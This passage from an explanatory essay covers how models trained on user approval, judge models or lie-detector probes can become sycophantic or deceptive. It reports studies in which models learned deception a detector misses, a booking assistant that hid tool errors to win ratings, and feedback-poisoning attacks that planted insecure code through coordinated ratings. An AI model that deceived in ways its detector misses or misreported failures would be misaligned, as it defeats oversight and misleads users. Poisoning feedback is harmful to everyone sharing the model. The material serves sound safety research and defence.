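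Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judge models whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. Replacing users with a judge model doesn't remove sycophancy if the judge's instructions reward the same pleasantness.

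Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without any training. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Profiles and memories contain the kind of information that the model in the 2024 simulations used to single out susceptible users, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test whether training on approval would lead a model to exploit it that way.

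### Could the user see the mistake?

There is still a good case for learning from users. Their reactions are plentiful. If 0.1% of replies receive a heart, a service that sends 10 million replies a day would collect about 10,000 hearts daily. Reactions also come from the tasks people actually use the model for. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on users' written feedback improved performance on reasoning and other tasks, though it used a fixed set of past conversations and only proposed doing the same with a continually updated model.

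Users can also catch errors that a judge model misses, as with the café that had closed. A judge model may give a program a high score because the code looks right, even though the user has run it and seen it crash.

Both examples involve something the user could check. If users object whenever they believe an answer is wrong, the error multiplier is the share of false answers they recognize as false minus the share of true answers they wrongly reject. The values below are illustrative.

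| Answer | False answers users recognize | True answers users reject | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program the user runs at once | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| A summary of the user's own report | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| A filing deadline in a foreign country | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| A fact that contradicts a popular belief | 10% | 60% | −0.50 |

More feedback helps with the program and the summary, but it adds only noise with the deadline and teaches the model the error with the popular belief. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on user reactions in WildChat, its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions didn't fall, contrary to what the last row would lead us to expect, perhaps because such questions seldom came up in the conversations.

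A developer could use reactions only for answers that users can check and send the rest to a fact-checker, but the model's own behaviour affects what users can check. In the booking simulations, a model earned better ratings when it hid the tool's error than when it reported the error and let the user see the failure. Training on approval can therefore reduce how often users detect failures, which makes their approval less useful as a score.

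## What happens when a lie detector supplies the reward

A lie detector might catch the booking assistant's false claims of success, because it reads the activations of a model that has just processed the tool's error message. Training could then penalize the lie even though the user was satisfied.

The penalty applies only to deception that the detector catches. Training can therefore raise the score either by making the model honest or by making its deception harder to detect. In both cases the detector stops flagging answers, so the score alone can't show which has happened.

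### An experiment in which undetected lies pay

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when each outcome occurs. They imagined a developer with two groups of reviewers to label training answers. Expensive reviewers recognize deception and reject it, while cheap reviewers miss it and prefer the deceptive answer. The developer can't afford expensive reviewers for every answer, so it uses a lie detector to select which answers they see.

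The experiments used fixed scores in place of both groups. An undetected deceptive answer scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected deceptive answer −1.

The researchers used language models to write 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app's log records that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident. The deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

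An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the information in the prompt, so the researchers didn't have to establish what the model believed about the outside world. This definition leaves out answers that are literally true but misleading, such as "Every test I ran passed."

The researchers trained the detector, a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 5% of the examples. It separated truthful from deceptive answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993, far better than lie detectors usually perform on unfamiliar lies. The researchers could vary the detection rate from about 35% to almost 100% by moving the detector's threshold.

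### When honesty scores better on average

If the detector catches a share d of deceptive answers, the average score for deception is:

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

A truthful answer always scores 1 because an expensive reviewer corrects any false alarm. Truthful answers therefore score higher on average whenever d is above one-third.

A developer might want a detector because reviews are expensive. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are deceptive and the developer can pay for 18,000 reviews. Reviewing answers at random would catch 15% of the deceptive ones, so deceptive answers would earn an average reward of 1.55, more than honest answers would.

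Alternatively, the developer could use 3,000 reviews to find 300 deceptive answers and train a detector on them. Cundy and Gleave found that a detector trained on so few examples could catch 80% of deceptive answers, with a 5% false alarm rate. Reviewing everything it flagged would take the other 15,000 reviews. The reward for a deceptive answer would then average −0.4.

The trained models did not always follow these averages. In one run, the detector caught 57% of the deceptive answers in the dataset, which gives deception an average reward of 0.29 and should favour honesty by a wide margin. But after training, 93% of the model's answers were deceptive.

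### Why a trained model can depart from the average

A lie detector's detection rate is measured on a fixed set of deceptive answers. A model in training can produce a different mix, and training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a reference model gives truthful answers 80% of the time. Another 16% of its answers are deceptive ones that the detector catches 90% of the time, and the remaining 4% are deceptive ones that it catches only 10% of the time. Overall, the detector catches 74% of the deceptive answers, well above one-third. But the easily detected answers score −0.7 on average, while the rarely detected ones score 1.7, more than the 1 that truthful answers score.

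Training with a KL penalty converges to a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(score/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. The table gives the resulting mixture for several values of β, and the share of all answers that the detector would flag if it made no false alarms.

| Weight on the KL penalty | Truthful | Deceptive, easily detected | Deceptive, seldom detected | Flagged |
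|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| 1 | 88% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 83% | Under 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 10% |

Training with the strongest penalty reduces deception from 20% to 12%, while training with the weakest raises it to 98%. In every row, the detector flags fewer answers than it did before training, so a developer who watched only the flags would see an improvement even where deception rose.

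When the KL penalty is weak, the detector must catch more than a third of each kind of deceptive answer the model can find, not just more than a third of deceptive answers on average. If it caught 40% of the kind that is harder to detect, those answers would earn an average reward of 0.8, and training would favour the truth whatever the weight of the KL penalty.

A harsher score for detected deception would also help. At −10 instead of −1, deception with a 10% chance of detection would average only 0.8. But this does nothing about deception that the detector never catches, and false alarms would lower the scores of honest answers more if nobody reviews them. With a 5% false alarm rate, honest answers would average only 0.45, so deception that is harder to detect would again score higher than honesty.

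### The trained models

Cundy and Gleave used the scores of the two answers in each pair to set the odds that each would become the preferred one. By their formula, an undetected lie beats the truthful answer about 73% of the time. A detected lie should beat it about 12% of the time, although the paper gives this figure as 5%.

They then trained models in two ways. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer in each stored pair more likely than the other. The model writes no answers during this training. For Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reward model was first trained to reproduce the labels. The model in training then wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from the reward model's scores. The lie detector influenced GRPO training only through the reward model.

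Three of the trained models show the contrast:

| Method | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, so the first and last of these models became more honest. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences are uncertain.

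Across the GRPO runs, deception rose above 85% once the detection rate fell below about 70 to 75%. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and increased gradually as the detector got worse.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt from the model and reinforces those that score well, so a successful deceptive answer can quickly become common. DPO has only one stored pair of answers per prompt, which makes it hard for the model to learn what separates detected from undetected deception. The model still learns the labels' general preference for deceptive answers, which may explain why deception increased gradually under DPO.

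A more accurate reward model made GRPO riskier. When the researchers trained the reward model on the detector's scores instead of on preferences derived from them, models gave more deceptive answers at the same detection rate. About 25% of their answers were deceptive when the detector caught 88% of lies, and about 90% when it caught 70%. Improving the reward model doesn't replace improving the detector, because a reward model that matches the detector more closely also misses more of the same lies.

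The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected deception when the penalty was weak, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew stronger. At a detection rate of about 90%, changing the penalty had much less effect. The penalty worked in part because the reference model seldom lied. If the reference model had been deceptive, a strong penalty would have preserved the deception.

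The researchers also trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. All three sizes became mostly honest when the detection rate was above 90%. Larger models could turn out more honest or more deceptive. Probes separated truthful from deceptive answers slightly better in larger models, reaching an AUC of 0.995 at 70 billion parameters. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, so a few undetected lies might be enough to teach them that deception is rewarded.

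### Removing the human reviewer

In the main experiments, an expensive reviewer checked every flag. Cundy and Gleave also ran a variant without this check, in which truthful answers scored −1 whenever the detector wrongly flagged them. This variant is closer to a system that updates in use from automatic scores, which has no such reviewer. In a typical setup with 60,000 deceptive answers, skipping the check saves 48,600 expensive reviews.

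With a false alarm rate of f, honesty scores 1 − 2f on average. It then outscores lying when the detection rate d is above (1 + 2f)/3. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this threshold is about 34%, so removing the reviewer barely changes it.

The preliminary results resembled those of the main experiment at detection rates between 50% and 90%, and models trained at rates between 80% and 90% were mostly honest. Above 90%, deception increased again, and one model trained with a 95% detection rate lied much more than the others. To catch the last few lies, the researchers had to lower the detector's threshold, which produced many more false alarms. Those false alarms may have helped the reward model learn what triggers the detector rather than what makes an answer deceptive.

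The threshold that catches the most lies may therefore not be the best one for an automatic scorer. This evidence comes from a few runs, so it is a reason to test several thresholds, but the 80–90% range may not apply to another detector.

The experiment covers only one dataset and assumes that undetected deception scores higher than honesty. It shows that training with a lie detector can end in either honesty or undetected deception, and which settings favour each. The exact detection rate at which the outcome changes probably depends on the dataset.

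### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, used probes to reward better behaviour in a setting where false answers earned nothing extra. They wanted a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Their system works as follows:

1. A probe locates each checkable claim in an answer, such as a name or a date.
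2. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage to that effect.
4. A further probe scores the passage by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.

In one published example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times. It then corrected the number to seven and added that he had won them all as a player.

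The score also depended on whether the original model judged the passage readable and relevant. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, since a correction needs the right fact. To keep the model from learning to retract everything, the training program pushed it towards about 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The main result was 58% fewer hallucinations after 360 training steps. This figure describes the trained model together with the probes, which continued to run while it answered questions. For each flagged claim, the system also generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to help choose the best. The reduction had three sources:

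| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevented later false claims | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims | 13% |

For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model would make about 90 without the probes and 42 with them. The original model would make about 69 if it used the probes and inserted its own corrections. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking and correcting answers as the model wrote them. A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only a 10% reduction in false claims.

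That smaller gain doesn't seem to have come from saying less. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In blind comparisons of paired answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests were also similar, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so the evaluation would miss any mistakes the probes had learned from its labels. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but can't rule out errors outside the samples.

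### Frozen and current detectors

A detector can read the activations of the model that wrote the answer or those of a frozen earlier version that processes the same text. If it reads the current model, training can change how the model represents a false statement, and the score may improve even though the answer stays the same. Training can't alter the frozen version, so when the detector reads that one, the score can improve only if the answer changes.

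Prasad and colleagues say this arrangement kept their model from learning to evade the probes. They also found that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This suggests that training didn't disrupt the representations the probes relied on, though the comparison covers only one training run.

But freezing the detector doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model can still learn to write answers that the detector misjudges. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and some of their models still became almost entirely deceptive.

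The results probably differ because the experiments rewarded different things. Cundy and Gleave's experiment gave the highest score to undetected deception, while Goodfire's gave it to a convincing correction or retraction and did not reward the model for making the original false claim. Goodfire also took the reward only from the probes that grade corrections and retractions, so training put no direct pressure on the probes that find false claims. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still lead a model to evade the reward probes.

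A frozen detector has a different weakness, because it doesn't learn when the model does. Suppose an update teaches the moon chatbot that Saturn has the most known moons. The frozen copy still represents Jupiter as the answer, so its probe might flag "Saturn" as false and push the model back towards the old mistake. A frozen lie detector could also mistake an honest error for a lie if an update gave the model a false belief that the copy doesn't share.

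Reading the current model avoids both mismatches, but the detector then needs regular checks as the weights change. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) says that tools for reading a model's internals can become outdated during training, and calls this perhaps the most challenging technical problem for the company's approach. Retraining the detector after each update could restore its accuracy, but it could also make the underlying problem worse by repeatedly pushing the model toward deception that each new detector misses.

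Using the current model's activations also takes less computation, because the model already produces them when it writes an answer. A frozen copy has to process the answer in a second pass and may double the memory needed for the weights. If the updates are confined to a LoRA adapter, the two versions can share their main weights, but the second pass still takes computation.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

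Many safety researchers object to using interpretability, the methods for reading what a model represents internally, in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends some versions of the practice, quotes two influential objections. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how it reached that output.

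The most persuasive reason for this rule is that developers need an independent test. Suppose a probe flags 15% of a model's answers, then only 2% after further training. If the developer changed the training data without using the probe, the drop is evidence that the model has become more honest. If the developer trained directly on the probe's verdicts, the model may have become honest, or the probe may have stopped working without the developer knowing. A second probe may not settle the question, since a similar probe could fail in the same way.

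However, training only on outputs doesn't remove the incentive to deceive, as the booking simulations showed. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, an undetected lie would win 73% of comparisons if the developer had no detector and no expensive reviewers. Every training score is an imperfect substitute for what the developer wants, but a probe might at least penalize some lies that a user or a judge model can't detect.

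Goodfire accepts that simple ways of training against a probe fail. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argues that developers should avoid "fighting" gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights. If the training data keeps pushing a model towards a behaviour, blocking one internal route to it will eventually lead the model to learn another. A method is more likely to keep working if the behaviour the developer wants is also the easiest way to score well. Both experiments fit this principle, since Goodfire's model could score well by correcting itself, while a mediocre detector let Cundy and Gleave's models score higher by being dishonest.

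McGrath also proposes using separate tools for training and testing. Probes that take little compute could supply scores during training. Slower methods, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, could examine the trained model before release. He describes this solution as hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. He also concedes that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent information may not be independent enough. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, likewise describes the techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today.

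In the experiments, training on a lie detector made some models more honest, which counts against the view that it always teaches evasion. But the results do support the critics' warning about measurement. Cundy and Gleave knew which answers were deceptive because they had built the dataset and could compare each answer with the prompt. A developer without that knowledge couldn't have used the training detector's flags to tell the honest models from the deceptive ones. The case for training on a detector is therefore much stronger when the developer has another reliable way to measure honesty.

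Most answers from the deceptive GRPO model scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of them, though it would also have produced more false alarms.

### What this suggests for live updates

Neither experiment updated a model in a live service, so applying their results to one requires inference. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on relevant answers, off-policy training, a strong penalty for departing from an honest reference model, and separate monitoring that is not used in training. Most of these conditions would be hard to meet with a model that learns continuously from its own conversations.

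A model that keeps updating its weights in use trains on-policy, meaning that it learns from its own current answers. Each update changes the answers it gives next, and the new answers may deceive in ways the detector misses. The GRPO runs used 150,000 answers and compared eight per prompt. A service that sends 10 million replies a day would produce that many answers in about 22 minutes, although it would usually have only one per prompt. Even a rare kind of undetected deception would probably appear often enough for training to reinforce it, if it scored well.

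Detection rates are also likely to be too low. At a 1% false alarm rate, the corrected Apollo probe had a detection rate of 73%, and the best detector on Liars' Bench had 47%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, training with GRPO at detection rates that low often produced deceptive models. A stronger KL penalty could compensate, but it would also slow the learning that live updates are meant to provide. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a penalty is practical for the largest models, since developers now use weaker ones when they train models to reason.

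Whether a model gains from undetected deception depends on what else contributes to its score. It gains little if the only other component is a fact-checker that catches the same falsehoods, but if the other component is user approval, it has the same incentive to deceive as in the experiment.

Suppose users' ratings average 0.6 when a booking assistant falsely claims success and −0.2 when it admits the failure, as in the bus example. The developer subtracts a penalty c whenever the detector flags an answer. Honesty then has the higher average score if:

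c(d − f) > 0.8

Here d is the detection rate for the false claim and f is the false alarm rate for the honest admission. If d is 47% and f is 1%, the penalty must exceed about 1.74. If d rises to 73%, the penalty only has to exceed about 1.11. But some detectors tend to flag particular honest statements, as one did with "I do not know." If the detector flags honest admissions more often than false claims, d − f is negative and a larger penalty makes the problem worse.

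A developer could try to keep DPO's advantages by collecting live conversations, labelling them with the detector and training on the stored answers in batches. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this would be safer than GRPO for a single round. But the updated model would produce the next batch, so any deception that survived one round would enter the training data for the next. The booking assistant learned to lie in this way, from stored conversations collected in rounds. Its training used no lie detector, so it doesn't show that repeated DPO with one would fail, but it suggests that the gap between DPO and GRPO could narrow over repeated rounds.

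## How users can manipulate what the model learns

Users sometimes approve a false answer by mistake, but they can also practice feedback poisoning, which means deliberately giving misleading feedback so that training changes the model in a way they want. For instance, a company might want a chatbot to repeat a false story about a rival, or a criminal might want a coding assistant to leave out a security check.

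### Prompts, feedback and the judge's reading matter

Users influence training at three points, starting with the prompts they choose. Every prompt produces an answer that the service may score and train on, so people who keep asking about one obscure subject increase its share of the training data. This matters even if users cannot affect the scores. For example, if answers are scored by a fact-checker with an out-of-date database, more questions about recently changed facts will make the model unlearn the current facts faster.

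User feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a "thanks", becomes the score r in the update rule, but users can only reward or penalize what the model wrote.

Third, users can manipulate the text that an automated judge reads. OpenClaw-RL turns users' corrections into hints. A false correction therefore has more effect than a thumbs-down, because it supplies a wrong answer along with the penalty. The judge is also a language model, so wording in the conversation may change its verdict, much as the word "Certainly" was enough to get a good score from one of the faulty scorers in the arithmetic experiments. A fact-checker that searches the web can also be manipulated through the pages it finds, since anyone may have written them.

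Because users share the same weights, all these influences also affect the answers other people get. Someone who asks about the subject later can't tell that a poisoned rating helped shape the answer.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users corrupting a model that learns from them. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages.

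*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes Microsoft's launch promise: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." In its first statement about the failure, Microsoft wrote, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The company then apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack in which some users had exploited a vulnerability.

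Microsoft confirmed that it meant Tay to learn and that users had worked together to attack it, but not that their messages had changed Tay's weights. PCWorld pointed out that Peter Lee, the author of Microsoft's apology, hadn't explained how the attack worked.

Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, and a press report in the AI Incident Database found that many of its nastiest posts were copies of this kind. This explains those posts more simply than the common account, repeated in O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, that Tay took in users' messages as training data. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* attributes the failure to a rule-based repeat feature and says Microsoft should have removed it before launch. Microsoft hasn't confirmed either explanation, and repetition can't explain everything, because Tay also denied the Holocaust in reply to a direct question.

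Tay is good evidence that people will organize against a public chatbot within hours. It is weak evidence that they can retrain one.

### The MIT experiments

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether ratings alone can teach a model something false. The study assumes an attacker with an ordinary account, who can choose prompts and rate the answers up or down but can't write the answers or access the training data.

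Ratings can only reinforce an answer that the model gives, so the attacker first has to get the model to give the false answer at least some of the time. The two models the researchers trained, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, produced the attacker's text in 68% and 47% of attempts. GPT-5, which they didn't train, did so in 43%.

They then built training sets of 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 (10%) simulated the attacker's conversations, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The main experiments trained a LoRA adapter on Zephyr with KTO, using each rating as a good or bad label. The test questions left out the attacker's instructions, so they measured what another user would see.

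| What the attacker promoted | Type of test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals as real | Choice of two answers | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two answers | Not reported | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended request | Not reported | 60% |

The last row is the most worrying for a live product, because users of a coding assistant make open-ended requests. The insecure programs worked but skipped a standard check on the identity of the website they connected to, so a user who ran one would probably be satisfied.

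False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. When the researchers asked what one of the invented animals was, the model fell back on what it had learned before, even after training on up to 5,000 answers with as many as 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned answers out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of replies. Hillel and colleagues suggest that overriding a model's existing knowledge is harder than making it favour a habit it already has. Writing insecure code is such a habit, since models have seen plenty of it.

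The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU knowledge test, it scored about 60% after learning about the animals, compared with 63.2% at the start, and its score rose by about 2 points after it learned the false news. A developer who checked only general knowledge before a release would have missed the poisoning.

A separate experiment produced much higher figures. The researchers put question-and-answer pairs they had chosen directly into the training set, and the model then gave the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of open-ended ones. Ordinary users lack this access to the training data, so the two figures measure how much a model can learn from preference training and are weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

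The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was only 5% on open-ended questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones, where KTO's was 51%. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the DPO results comparable to KTO's.

The study used simulated user logs and two small models rather than attacking a live product, and commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. The experiments show that a service that trained on unfiltered ratings could learn insecure habits from an ordinary account, but not whether any service is that exposed.

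### Two hundred ratings in a million

An attacker would have to submit an enormous number of ratings to supply 10% of all feedback on a popular chatbot, but fewer to supply 10% of the feedback on a single question.

Suppose a service collects a million ratings for an update, and 200 of them come from coordinated accounts. Those 200 are only 0.02% of the total, but if they all concern one obscure question that drew 50 honest ratings, they make up 80% of the 250 ratings on that question.

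Let a be the share of ratings on a question that come from coordinated users. If honest users always rate correctly and coordinated users always rate incorrectly, the share of false answers marked down is 1 − a and the share of truthful answers marked down is a, so the error multiplier is 1 − 2a.

| Honest ratings on the question | Coordinated share, with 200 ratings | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | −0.60 |
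| 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.98 |

Training makes the false answer to the obscure question more likely, but the same attack has a barely noticeable effect on the question with 20,000 honest ratings. The other 999,750 ratings don't help much with the obscure question, because feedback on recipes or holiday plans contains no evidence about it.

Honest users are also less reliable than this. If their ratings have a multiplier of 0.6, 30 coordinated ratings are enough to cancel 50 honest ones. If they can't judge the answer, such as one about a filing deadline in a foreign country, a single coordinated rating is enough to determine the direction of the expected update.

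### Does the number or the share matter?

Experiments with hidden triggers suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch on text that included a few documents meant to make them write gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

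Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from ratings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Adding more clean data had little effect on whether the trigger worked.

Hillel and colleagues report a similar result for ratings. With 100 poisoned answers and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The share of poisoned answers was about a tenth of the share in the main experiment, but the success rate was less than 8 percentage points lower.

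In all these experiments, almost none of the clean data concerned the poisoned subject. No clean document contained the trigger phrase, and the ordinary feedback came from a general collection. The results therefore fit the example of the obscure question, where the poisoned share of the relevant examples is what matters, and adding unrelated data doesn't change that share. They give little reason to think that 200 ratings could change an answer that thousands of honest users are also rating.

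Theoretical results are also mixed. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified decision problems in which the scores are a linear function of known features. It proves that in some of these problems the total tampering an attacker needs can shrink towards zero as a share of the training, while in others it must grow in proportion to the training. The difference is whether the attacker can make the behaviour they want look best by changing only the scores of its alternatives. Nobody has shown which kind of problem a chatbot's training resembles.

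Souly and colleagues also found that a model needed more poisoned examples to learn the planted behaviour when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because it has to be trained on them in several separate steps. If so, a service that makes many small updates could be easier to poison than one that trains on the same ratings in a few large batches. But further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour, so an attacker might have to keep supplying feedback.

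### Limits on accounts and averages

A defence has to work even when an attacker controls many accounts. It should also let the model learn from a small number of honest users who are right, such as the few customers who know that a café has closed.

The simplest measure is to limit how much one account can contribute. If each account may rate a question only once, clicking 200 times has no more effect than clicking once, but someone with 200 accounts still counts 200 times. The limit can even help that attacker. Suppose five specialists supplied the 50 honest ratings on the obscure question, ten each. The limit cuts their ratings to five, so the attacker's share rises from 80% to almost 98%. Requiring a phone number or a payment makes extra accounts more expensive, but it also excludes honest people who can't or won't provide one.

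Robust averaging limits the influence of unusual ratings. A trimmed mean, for example, discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. If 50 coordinated accounts rate a false answer 1 and 200 honest users rate it −1, discarding the top and bottom 20% removes all the coordinated ratings. But if 200 accounts are coordinated and only 50 users are honest, the same trimming removes all the honest ratings and raises the false answer's average from 0.6 to 1.

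The trimmed mean drops extreme values before averaging, which removes the input of whoever is outnumbered. It therefore fails when many coordinated accounts outnumber honest users on a rare topic, and it discards the input of honest minorities on any topic. Averaging over larger groups of questions would make the attackers a minority again, but the trimmed mean would then discard specialists' corrections too.

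### Fact checks, delay and separate adapters

An independent fact check doesn't depend on votes, so an attacker gains nothing from extra accounts alone. It can also confirm a minority's answer when the evidence supports it. The main drawback is that checking claims by web search takes far more computing than collecting ratings. A service could save money by checking only the questions on which ratings suddenly increase, or by checking a repeated answer only once.

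Checking answers against the web is least reliable for obscure questions, which are also the easiest to poison. Such a question may have only one relevant web page, and the attacker may have written it. The check can also reject true information from honest users. If a user reports that a café has just closed but the web still lists it as open, the checker will mark the user wrong. A fact-checker would pass insecure code, which makes no false claim, so catching it requires a separate security test.

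Delayed learning means holding ratings for days or weeks before training on them. The delay gives the developer time to notice that 200 new accounts all rated the same question, and to discard the ratings of accounts it later bans. Meanwhile, the model keeps repeating mistakes that honest users have already corrected, and the stored answers become less like its current ones. Attackers can also try to avoid detection by spreading their ratings over time. The rules for spotting coordination, rather than the delay itself, might exclude honest users. When a bus timetable changes, dozens of people in one town may correct the same answer on the same day, and their ratings would look much like an attack.

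Separate adapters offer the strongest protection against an attacker with many accounts. If each user's feedback changes only that user's adapter, someone with 200 accounts can spoil only those 200 adapters. Separate adapters also serve minorities well, because each one follows its owner's feedback, however unusual. But the developer gives up pooled experience, which seemed to be the best reason for changing the weights, so the specialists' correction never reaches the people who need it. If the developer later merges what the adapters have learned into the shared weights, the attacker's influence returns too. A company-wide adapter is a compromise, but any employee's feedback can still change it for everyone at the company.

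### Training that resists reversed labels

The remaining approach changes the training method. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses some of the labels in DPO's training data, so that the worse answer in a pair counts as the better one. Their method calculates how much damage a reversal could do to each pair:

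s = β‖ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)‖

Here ψ turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers, the bars measure the distance between the two lists, and β is a constant from DPO. The more the two answers differ, the higher s is, whichever one is labeled better. The developer chooses a number K, and the method drops the K pairs with the highest s. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead, and neither version checks which labels are false.

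The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after reversing 30% of the labels. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on the original labels, so lower is better. When they reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest s, ordinary DPO ended at 0.155, the softer version at 0.064 and full removal at 0.018. This test favours the method most, because the attack reversed the kind of pair that the method removes. The gain was small against an attack with a specific target behaviour. Full removal combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

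Yang and colleagues prove limits on the damage from any attack that reverses up to K labels. The limits depend on the number of reversed labels, so splitting an attack across many accounts makes no difference. But the developer has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more honest comparisons than necessary. In tests with fewer reversed labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The proofs apply only to a simple model that computes preferences from fixed text features, and the researchers have only preliminary results for more complex models.

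The method ignores who supplied a label, so it doesn't single out minorities. It can still remove their most useful feedback, because the model often learns most from comparisons between two very different answers. The method is also poorly suited to obscure questions, because its guarantee becomes looser when the data contains few comparisons of a given kind. If the million ratings were comparisons and the developer set K to exactly 200, the method would drop the 200 pairs with the largest differences in the whole dataset, and possibly none of them would concern the question under attack.

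## What many successive updates do to a model

A poisoned rating or a wrong score first harms the model in a single update. The model then answers the next day's questions with the changed weights, and some of those answers become training data for the following update. The error can therefore keep growing even if nobody adds to it.

### How errors compound

Suppose that each night a model learns to imitate the answers a scorer passed during the day. If training makes the model's answers match the passed ones exactly, each night changes the odds of a truthful answer as follows:

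new odds = old odds × (1 − f)/(1 − d)

Here 1 − f is the share of truthful answers that the scorer passes, and 1 − d is the share of false answers it passes. The scorer in the moon example has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it multiplies the odds of a truthful answer by 3 each night. A model that starts at 60% truthful reaches 82% after one night and 93% after two. On a topic where the scorer flags 60% of truthful answers and 20% of false ones, the odds halve every night, and the model falls from 60% to 16% in three nights. As with single updates, the model becomes more truthful when the error multiplier, d − f, is positive and less truthful when it is negative.

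This calculation assumes that the scorer's accuracy never changes. If the model grades its own answers, every update also changes the scorer, and a model that has learned to answer "Jupiter" may start to flag "Saturn". The calculation also assumes that many answers pass. If only two answers pass in a day and one of them is wrong, half of that night's training data is wrong, however accurate the scorer is on average.

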